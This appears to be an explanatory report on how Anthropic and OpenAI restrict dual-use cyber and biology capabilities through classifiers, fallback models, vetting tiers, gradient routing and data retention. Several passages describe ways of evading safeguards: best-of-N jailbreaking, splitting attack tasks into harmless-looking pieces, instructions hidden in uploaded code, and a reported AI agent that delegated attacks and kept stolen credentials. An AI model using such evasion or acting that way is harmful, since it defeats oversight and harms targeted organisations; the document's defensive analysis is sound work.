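| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in Fable 5 | Across its products, compared with launch |
| 1 September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Fable 5.1 | Claude Code, its programming tool, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
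| 9 November | About 55% fewer blocks in Fable 5.2: 60% fewer for cyber, 40% fewer for biology | Early tests on claude.ai, Claude Code and the work assistant Cowork, compared with Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% figure more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless requests about basic biology and medicine. So someone asking about a blood test should notice a large improvement, but a virologist may notice hardly any.

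The 60% reduction in September came partly from a policy change that let everyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifier had also improved. Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related sessions from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5, because Anthropic had kept a wider margin for the stronger model. This test depends on which sessions the language model counted as defensive.

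The November figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), which also reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards are as robust as before. If the two cyber reductions multiply, 100 interventions under Fable 5 would become 40 under Fable 5.1 and 16 under Fable 5.2. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products, and it does not show how many of the remaining 16 are mistakes.

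### Fallback

When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic usually passes it to an older model. At Fable 5's launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Opus 4.8 handled all of these requests. Since August, flagged biology requests have gone to the newer Opus 5 instead.

Fallback limits what an attacker can gain from a request that the classifiers catch. In Anthropic's tests of cyber capabilities, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave no extra help with cyber tasks, at least to users who did not get around the classifiers. But fallback does not protect against requests that the classifiers miss, and for those they catch, it is only as safe as the weaker model.

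A coding benchmark gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for honest users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two models share weights, so the safeguards probably account for most of the five-point difference. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. On a benchmark of general computer use, the Fable models got zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened.

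The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users who dislike being sent to Opus 5% of the time should compare this with using Opus all the time, since Anthropic was never going to offer everyone Mythos. This is a good answer for most people, but a weaker one for security and biology teams, whose requests are most likely to be flagged. Unpredictable switching can also be a nuisance in itself. Axios quoted Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

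Anthropic tells users when a fallback happens. At the June launch, it also announced hidden interventions for some requests about AI development, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that would silently make its own answers worse, and Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers. Notices help attackers slightly by showing them which attempts failed, but without notices, honest researchers cannot tell a deliberately poor answer from the best the model can do.

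### A separate, more permissive model

Relaxing the classifiers for a trusted account does not remove refusals trained into the model. OpenAI therefore also makes separate versions for vetted defenders by fine-tuning a finished model to accept more security work.

The first was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI released to a limited group in April 2026. OpenAI made the model less likely to refuse and trained it for additional cyber capabilities. Vetted users could, for example, use it to analyse compiled software for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May and differed from the standard GPT-5.5 mainly in that it refused fewer requests. OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test, and recommended that most defenders start with GPT-5.5 with relaxed classifiers. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised work that this setup still refused, such as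 simulated attacks on a client's systems.

A separate model lets the developer change how the model behaves for one group without changing it for everyone else. But the fine-tuned version will also be more willing to help anyone who gains access to it. OpenAI therefore combines it with stronger verification and monitoring. It also warned that it might limit access where it cannot see how customers use the model, a particular problem when customers reach it through another company's platform.

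The developer must also train, test and run another model, and repeat the work when the standard model changes. Anthropic avoids this by using the same weights for both groups. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both versions of $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens.

### Products that return only the result

Claude Security, which runs Mythos 5.2 in the background, scans a customer's code for flaws, suggests patches for a person to review, and tracks whether the customer has fixed each flaw. According to Pogorelec, any Claude Enterprise customer can use it, even without approval under the Cyber Verification Program.

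OpenAI's Codex Security works in a similar way. It first builds a *threat model*, which describes what an attacker might want from the customer's software and how they might get it. It then explores possible attacks, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes repairs. The system may have to do some offensive work to confirm a flaw, but the customer requests and receives a repair. By April 2026, OpenAI credited it with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

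This method is precise because the developer chooses both the task and the form of the answer. Some risk remains, because someone who submitted stolen code would get a list of its weaknesses, and even a patch shows a skilled reader where the flaw was. The method also helps only with tasks that the developer has built a product for, so a security team that wants to study new malware or rehearse a break-in still needs direct access to the model.

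### Separation inside the weights

The methods above leave the dangerous capability in the weights and control who can use it. Researchers are also studying how to keep a capability out of the weights, or confine it to a part of them that the developer can remove.

The simplest approach is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. A filtered model also lacks the same knowledge for every user, so a developer that wanted to serve vetted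 biologists would need a second model.

*Gradient routing* could avoid training two models. In ordinary training, each example produces a *gradient*, which indicates how to change every weight so that the model does better on that example. If *θ* stands for the weights, *g*(*x*) for the gradient from example *x*, and *η* for the size of the step, the simplest training rule is

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* *g*(*x*).

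Cloud and colleagues, in *Gradient Routing* (2024), added a mask, *m*(*x*), that depends on the example:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* *m*(*x*) ⊙ *g*(*x*).

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight's gradient is multiplied by its entry in the mask. An entry of 0 leaves the weight unchanged, and an entry of 1 lets it change as usual. For virology texts, a developer could use a mask that allows changes only in one small module, so that knowledge of virology collects there. Deleting the module after training should remove most of that knowledge. The developer could then give vetted users the complete model and give the public the version without the module. In experiments, the method could confine a capability even when only part of the relevant data was labelled.

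This tolerance matters because nobody can label a huge training set perfectly. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues tested a variant by training a model on English Wikipedia and removing its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, their method removed the target knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering caused. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. However, the model was tiny by commercial standards, and biology articles are easier to identify than the skills behind an exploit, many of which are ordinary programming skills.

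*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes instead using such modules to help sort a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology. The system would release an answer only if the user's verified credentials met the requirements for its category. The modules would be small parts of the model itself, trained by gradient routing. An outside classifier is usually weaker than the model it monitors and may be unable to interpret a sophisticated answer, but a module inside the model would not have that disadvantage. The design is theoretical, and the paper leaves open how to verify users and define the categories.

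### The six methods compared

In this table, precision means how well a method separates legitimate from harmful use, and reversibility means how easily the developer can loosen or tighten the method. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Method | Precision | Robustness | Cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Low for dual-use work; same for every user | Moderate; false claims and long conversations can weaken it | Little beyond normal training | Slow; needs more training |
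| Account-dependent classifiers | Fairly high, and improving | High with a wide margin; weaker against divided tasks | Extra computing and false positives | Fast for one account; slower if the classifier needs retraining |
| Fallback | Same as the classifier that triggers it | Limits help only with requests that the classifier catches | Weaker answers for some honest users | Fast |
| Permissive variant | Good between groups of users; lower between requests | Depends heavily on vetting and monitoring | Another model to train, test and run | Fast to withdraw; slow to retrain |
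| Output-only product | High for the tasks it covers | High against direct requests; results can still be misused | A new product for each kind of task | Fast |
| Weight-level separation | Good for distinct subjects; doubtful for overlapping skills | Promising, but tested mainly on small models | Changes to the main training run | Easy with a removable module; slow with filtered data |

The ratings assume that the weights stay on servers the developer controls. If the weights were stolen, only weight-level separation would still hinder the thief much. Someone who copied a public model without its virology module would have to rebuild the missing knowledge, provided the developer kept the complete version somewhere safer.

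## Who is let in, and how are they checked?

A developer that relaxes its safeguards for some accounts has to decide which ones. It can rarely identify malicious users from their requests alone, because they are few and ask for similar things to honest users.

Suppose again that 100 requests in 1,000,000 are malicious, and that the developer's only classifier flags 95% of malicious requests and 5% of honest ones. It would flag 95 malicious requests and 49,995 honest ones. Only about 0.19% of the flagged requests would be malicious, because the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are malicious, is so low.

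An identity check gives the developer information that the request does not contain. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that every user sends the same number of requests. If vetting keeps out 90% of malicious users and admits 80% of honest ones, the admitted users send 10 malicious requests and 799,920 honest ones. Vetting then reduces the malicious share of requests from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000.

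The developer can now relax the safeguards for this group, but any attackers in it will benefit too. The table compares three policies on the assumption that admitted users face no classifier and everyone else keeps using the public version.

| Policy | Malicious requests that succeed | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier for everyone | 5 | 49,995 |
| Vetting, with no classifier for admitted users | 14.5 | 9,999 |
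| No classifier for anyone | 100 | 0 |

Under the vetting policy, rejected users send 90 malicious requests, and on average 4.5 get past the public classifier. Admitted users send the other 10, all of which get through. Vetting spares honest users about 40,000 wrongly blocked requests, but almost three times as many malicious requests succeed as under the strict policy. Only relaxing the safeguards for everyone is less safe.

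Each failure can also be worse, because an attacker on an approved account can ask openly for an exploit instead of having to disguise the work or split it into pieces, as on a public account. Developers therefore keep some safeguards on approved accounts. If a lighter classifier stopped six of the ten malicious requests from admitted users, the total in the example would fall from 14.5 to 8.5.

Vetting also makes it harder for people to return after their accounts are closed, a benefit these figures leave out. Without an identity check, such as showing a passport, they can come back the next day with a new email address. But attackers have more to gain from approval than most honest users do, so they may try harder to get it. They can also steal an approved user's account.

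The fullest public rules on admission come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's move from invitations to applications

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. About 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview when Project Glasswing started in April, and on 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. It chose organisations whose code was so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few partners in the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

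According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, all these partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 when it came out later that month. But access narrowed for a time. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that after a US government order interrupted access, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it was also available only to US organisations. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing with the US government, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

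Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which at first covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out the rules as of July. The programme was free and had a single level of access. Approval unlocked dual-use work but not prohibited uses such as writing ransomware. Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. It expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and provided an appeal form.

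On 6 October, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to CVP applicants and divided the programme into three tiers. Security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that existing Glasswing members would move to the highest tier, Specialized Access. The table gives the rules as they stood after the release of Mythos 5.2 in November. *Penetration testing* means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses, and a *red team* is a group that plays the attacker.

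| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Attacking critical systems with permission, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
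| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing firm or team | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious intent. The biology safeguards also stay in place at every tier. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, so a water company that wants to protect its own network does not need the tier for attacking water systems.

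Review times suggest that the higher tiers require a lot of human judgement. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days. It later set a two-week target for Red Team Access but missed it because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it.

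Proof of identity does not guarantee admission. Anthropic also has reasonable concerns that an applicant cannot settle by uploading a certificate: whether the organisation's main business is defence, whether someone could divert the capability to other uses, and whether local law could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

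Some defenders lack the staff to use a powerful model even if they are approved. Two days after the new tiers opened, *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that sends engineers as well as models to defenders of power, water and transport systems. Anthropic also began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects.

### How a small testing firm applies

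A two-year-old penetration-testing firm with eight employees might want Claude to write exploits during tests, so it would need Red Team Access. The firm might have no accreditation and never have appeared in a public vulnerability report.

The firm needs an Enterprise subscription or an Anthropic API account, because a Team subscription qualifies only for Defense Access. An owner or administrator of the account must apply. That person supplies the firm's legal name, address and registration number, along with a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.

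The firm then has to show that it really does this work. A testing firm can qualify with one of the following in its own name:

- a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws;
- authority to assign numbers in that catalogue;
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams;
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST.

Since this firm has none of them, it needs four other things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

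Under these rules, a three-month-old firm could meet the evidence requirement with a single CVE credit, while an older firm that tests only private systems under confidentiality agreements would have to take the longer route, even if it had found hundreds of flaws that never reached a public catalogue. A skilled tester who works as an individual cannot get Red Team Access. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval.

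The firm must also declare that it runs background checks on its staff and has certain security controls, including sign-in methods that resist phishing. It could lie, but a false declaration would give Anthropic a reason to remove the firm later.

The firm gets approval two weeks or more after applying, but it still cannot use Claude to test its clients' systems, which is its whole business. Every tier covers only *internal use*, meaning work on the organisation's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Client work is *external use*, which needs a separate application.

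The firm can register its testing as a *managed service*. Its own staff must operate Claude and review the results. The client can't send requests to the model and may receive only the finished report or patch. To register, the firm describes the service, names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility, and waits about another week. It must apply again for each additional service, and it could be removed from the programme for serving clients without approval.

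The firm could not give clients a chat window for directing the model's attacks, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for such products. To test the systems that run a power grid for a client, the firm might also need Specialized Access.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers

OpenAI started with identity checks instead of a list of partners. When Trusted Access for Cyber opened on 5 February, individuals could verify their identity and organisations could apply for their teams. Researchers who wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Individuals had to provide a photo of a government-issued ID, which the identity company Persona processed. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers.

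In August, OpenAI named two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Red is for advanced work such as penetration testing and exploit development. To test how much each tier unlocks, OpenAI sent the models advanced requests, such as to bypass a login or chain several exploits, and counted how many they completed (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

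| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test. It removes the external safeguards but not the refusals trained into GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI mistakenly admitted an attacker to Blue, the attacker would gain little help with such requests. Admitting an attacker to Red would be much more serious, so it makes sense to check Red applicants more strictly.

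OpenAI limits Red to organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. They must also set up at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key, and choose a key for Daybreak. The required security setting turns off sign-in by password or by codes sent by email or text message. This protects the account from thieves, but OpenAI warns that someone who loses every key may never get back in. Existing individual members had until 1 October to comply.

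To apply, an organisation describes its security capabilities and planned work, and one of its administrators must submit the application. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

Approval for a tier does not unlock every model. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but users need Red for the same reduction on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. A team that stays in the same tier can therefore have less access with the latest model than it had with earlier ones.

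OpenAI also used Daybreak to stagger the release of a whole model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on 3 September that Daybreak customers would get GPT-6 Astra before ordinary subscribers. Many of those subscribers wanted the new model but had no interest in hacking. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the delay frustrated users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. The public later got Astra with standard safeguards.

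Government Trusted Access for Cyber is a separate version for defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government computer system or protected infrastructure. Contractors may use it for that work but not for their own corporate security or products. The terms forbid offensive operations, so an approved agency may not use the models to attack a foreign network.

### Vetting biologists

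Biologists have fewer convenient credentials than security testers. A tester can point to a catalogued flaw or a hacking certificate, but a virology degree shows only that someone has skills a bioterrorist would also need. Developers therefore look more closely at the institution that supervises the work.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out three principles for access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life sciences model. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have adequate oversight and controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users in a secure environment. The programme opened in April to large business customers in the United States, and OpenAI extended it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

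*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two access tiers OpenAI now offers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another, more demanding review. Organisations that pass it get a more capable model, and OpenAI monitors them less strictly than Discovery users, so a mistake in that review has more serious consequences.

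An authorised member of the organisation submits the application, with details of the research and its intended use. If OpenAI approves it, a verified owner or administrator must separately accept the terms before anyone can use the model. Academic labs at US universities apply through a separate route, with the lead scientist as the applicant. Government and public-health teams can also request access. OpenAI offers no route for independent biologists, although independent security researchers can join Daybreak Blue.

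OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes another, limited scheme for dual-use biology. Applicants have to ask their OpenAI account representative for a form. OpenAI then reviews their biosafety and security controls and the purpose of the work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access for work that the company's public safeguards block. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that professionals could not yet use Fable 5 for biology research and drug development. It developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. They used Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the cybersecurity safeguards stayed on. Since November, life scientists have been able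 to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's announcements include no list of required evidence comparable to the detailed one for penetration testers, so a biologist has much less idea in advance of what would be enough.

### Invitations or published criteria?

Inviting defenders lets a developer start with those who can protect the most people, such as the maker of a major operating system. A short list is also easier to check by hand, and criminals cannot apply to an invitation-only programme. But defenders who are not invited have no decision to appeal, and the developer has to know which defenders to invite. It can easily identify a large bank, but may overlook the two volunteers who maintain a small piece of code that the bank's software depends on.

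A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI argued against this approach, saying it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, which it could automate over time. With published criteria, applicants can see what they lack and try again. Anthropic, for instance, lets rejected CVP applicants reapply after seven days. But attackers can read the criteria too, and some may be able to assemble the right documents.

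The two methods also select for different things. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners because many people depended on their code, while an identity check establishes only that applicants are who they claim to be. An applicant who passes that check may have little to protect, and one whose code is critical may still have poor security. When a developer can admit only a few users, it has to judge how much good each could do, which it can't learn from an identity check.

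In practice, the companies have moved closer together. Anthropic now publishes criteria, and its requirements for testing firms are more specific than OpenAI's general list of factors. OpenAI still chooses a limited group for its most permissive models, and one of its criteria, an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, is hardly objective. Both companies rely mainly on identity checks at the lower access levels, where they can admit many people, and on judgement at the higher ones. These judgements also affect which security companies win business, since Axios observed that access to models now gives them a competitive advantage, as talent, data and infrastructure do.

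### What approved users agree to

Approved organisations also sign a contract. OpenAI's addendum for Trusted Access for Cyber requires the customer to guarantee that its application is accurate and to report any important changes. A false statement is a serious breach of the agreement, so OpenAI can remove a customer for lying on the form without proving that the customer attacked anyone.

The customer may use the programme only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. This includes penetration testing with permission, but not breaking into other people's systems, stealing credentials or helping anyone under sanctions. The provider usually cannot tell whether a system's owner has given permission, so it relies heavily on the customer's word. For an in-house red team, Anthropic requires confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

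Under OpenAI's addendum, a company may give access only to its own staff who need it, and may not share or sell the capabilities without written consent. Without this rule, an approved company could resell exploit writing through a website to people OpenAI had never checked. A company that wants to build a product for outside customers can apply to the OpenAI Daybreak partner programme, in which OpenAI's engineers help it build the product and its safeguards.

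The customer is also responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. It must *indemnify* OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if someone else brings a claim over a use that breaks the addendum. For example, if an employee used an approved account to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sued OpenAI, the employer could have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. The limits on liability in OpenAI's ordinary business agreement do not apply, so the customer could owe far more than it paid for the service. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt.

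This clause gives an established business a strong reason to guard its accounts and supervise its staff, but it would hardly worry a criminal using a shell company, because the company would have no money to pay. Under it, a small testing firm also takes on the same unlimited risk as a multinational, with much less money to cover it.

Both developers can withdraw access. Anthropic may narrow or end it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves broader rights. It may suspend or end access, without a refund, whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or business, and it may demand more documents or add new conditions. A security team that relies on one of these models could therefore lose access in the middle of an investigation, even if the team has done nothing wrong.

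## What must a company do to use restricted capabilities safely?

Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can check a company before approving it, but they cannot supervise its staff. An approved company therefore has to decide which employees need the restricted capabilities, protect their logins and limit what AI agents do on their behalf. The research firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), pointed out that customers depend on Fable 5's safeguards but cannot adjust them, and advised companies to add their own controls for anything they want to detect or prevent.

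### Which employees get which access

Consider again the payment company whose engineer wanted a test attack on its server. Suppose it has 300 developers, 20 security staff and a red team of six, and that Anthropic has approved it for Defense Access and Red Team Access. It also runs a chatbot, built on Claude, for the shops that take payments through it. The company could divide access like this:

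| Group | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 260 developers | No grant | The public models can already review their code and patch known flaws |
| 40 developers who confirm and repair reported flaws | Defense Access | The public safeguards may block attempts to confirm a flaw |
| 20 security staff | Defense Access | They investigate break-ins and analyse malware |
| 6 red-team members | Red Team Access | They write exploits and attack the company's own systems |
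| Customer chatbot | No grant | Its users are outsiders whom nobody has vetted |

This follows Anthropic's advice to treat each grant like any other privileged access and keep it separate from the others.

On most business accounts, an administrator must turn on restricted access after the company is approved. In the Claude Console, where companies manage API use, the administrator assigns the tier to a *workspace*, a compartment with its own members, credentials and settings. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator assigns it to a *role*, a set of permissions shared by a group of employees. Anthropic counts a company's Claude and Console accounts as separate organisations, so a company that wants restricted access in both has to apply twice. A Team plan gives access to every user, so the payment company could not use one to give its security staff access without also giving it to its 260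 ordinary developers.

Administrators also have to watch the 75-user limit for Red Team Access, because in the Console every administrator counts towards it, even those who never run a test. If five of the payment company's security staff are administrators, it uses 11 places. A company with 72 testers and five administrators would use 77, and all its workspaces, including the defenders', would lose their restricted access until it removed two people.

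Giving fewer people access also lowers the risk of theft. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of taking over each account in a year, independently of the others. If the company filled all 75 places, the chance of losing at least one account with Red Team Access that year would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%. With 11 accounts, it would be about 10%.

The chatbot needs its own workspace because a grant applies to the whole workspace. If the chatbot shared one with the red team, a shop owner who steered it off its usual subject might get it to produce an exploit. Anthropic does not let administrators assign a grant to the default workspace, so unsorted traffic does not get restricted access by accident.

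### Logins, keys and devices

Anthropic requires the following controls for Red Team Access. Each makes a particular kind of attack harder.

| Control | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | A fake sign-in page captures a password and a one-time code, and the attacker uses both at once |
| Short-lived credentials | A thief finds an old key in a code repository or a log file |
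| Company-domain accounts | A former employee keeps using a personal account that the company cannot close |
| Organisation-controlled devices | Malware on a home computer takes over a session after the user has signed in |
| Outbound network controls | An intruder sends stolen data out, or a test attack reaches a system outside the test |
| Background checks | Someone with a record of computer crime takes a job in order to get access |

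A physical security key protects against fake sign-in pages because it works only with the web address where the user registered it. If a user types a text-message code into a fake page, the attacker can use it on the real site.

An *API key* is a secret that a program sends with each request to identify itself. If a company replaces its keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average, which is long enough to write many exploits. Anthropic therefore recommends *Workload Identity Federation*, in which the program proves its identity through a system the company already uses, such as its cloud provider, and receives a temporary credential. An attacker who breaks into the server may still be able to use the program's access while inside, but will find no long-lived key to steal.

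The rules for Defense Access become stricter on 15 December 2026. Until then, staff need some form of multi-factor login, and API keys must expire within seven days. After that date, staff need phishing-resistant login, and the Console will not allow API keys in a Defense Access workspace. Workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access already have to turn API keys off. A workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements, so a company that uses a script with an API key to scan its code every night should change the script before the deadline.

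Specialized Access also requires malware protection on managed devices and single sign-on, which lets a company cut off a departing employee in one place.

The Console can verify some of these settings, but not whether the company has run its background checks. Even a check done honestly would miss an employee who turns to crime later. OpenAI ties its approval to particular organisation accounts, API keys and user IDs.

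### Work for customers

Work for customers needs Anthropic's separate approval, as it did for the small testing firm. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of external use:

| Kind | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the approved company's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive product without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open to applications, for Defense Access only and with data retention on |
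| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as sending prompts to the model | Not yet available |

Suppose the payment company wants to sell shops a tool that examines their checkout software and returns a list of repairs. The tool would be a constrained product if shops could only upload code and read the list. It would become unconstrained if the company also let shops ask the model their own questions.

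Anthropic probably holds back unconstrained products because they would let the seller's unvetted customers write the prompts, which would undo the vetting. In a managed service, an approved employee decides what to ask and what to hand over. A constrained product leaves those decisions to software, which is easier to fool. For example, a shop could hide instructions to the model in the code it uploads. This risk is a good reason to limit constrained products to the lowest tier and keep a record of their use.

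Companies that build general-purpose platforms on Claude can also give their users a link to apply directly to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access. Anthropic then vets the people who will write the prompts.

### Why detecting misuse can require stored data

Many regulated firms want *zero data retention* (ZDR), where the provider keeps no copy of their requests or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms have to control who sees confidential records. If they let another company store such data, they may also have to notify their customers and change their contracts.

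But a provider that discards everything can judge each request only on its own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Anyone who saw the 300 requests together would recognise the attack.

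Attackers can be harder to catch when they divide up their work. An intruder might ask for one script that lists the computers on a network, another that checks which accounts have administrator rights, and a third that compresses and uploads files, all of which system administrators also need. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic had documented in September, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

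Providers can detect some of this without keeping whole conversations. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice an account that triggers them hundreds of times, which should expose many best-of-N attacks. But these results do not help with requests that looked harmless when they arrived. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it also cannot search last week's ZDR traffic to see who used it.

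### The 30-day rule

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring that all requests and answers for these models be kept for 30 days, even when customers use the models through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Consumer accounts already had a retention period, so the change mainly affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). Forrester noted that the rule overrode agreements those businesses had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out at the time.

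Anthropic promised not to train models on this data or use it for anything except safety, which includes finding and reducing false positives. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or the law requires it to keep a copy.

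A company can limit how much of its work the rule affects. An organisation with ZDR can turn on retention for a single workspace, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The payment company could let developers use Fable 5.2 there and keep ZDR in another workspace, where an Opus model handles customer records. The vetted security staff have less choice, because the Cyber Verification Program requires retention for everyone enrolled except organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models, which can use the programme with ZDR, but only for internal work.

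### Buying access through a cloud company

The rule was particularly awkward for Amazon Bedrock customers because, with earlier models, their data had stayed inside Amazon's cloud and the model's developer never saw it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that using Fable 5 on Bedrock required accepting a setting that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. The security research firm Securosis complained that Bedrock was no longer a neutral intermediary and now merely passed data along.

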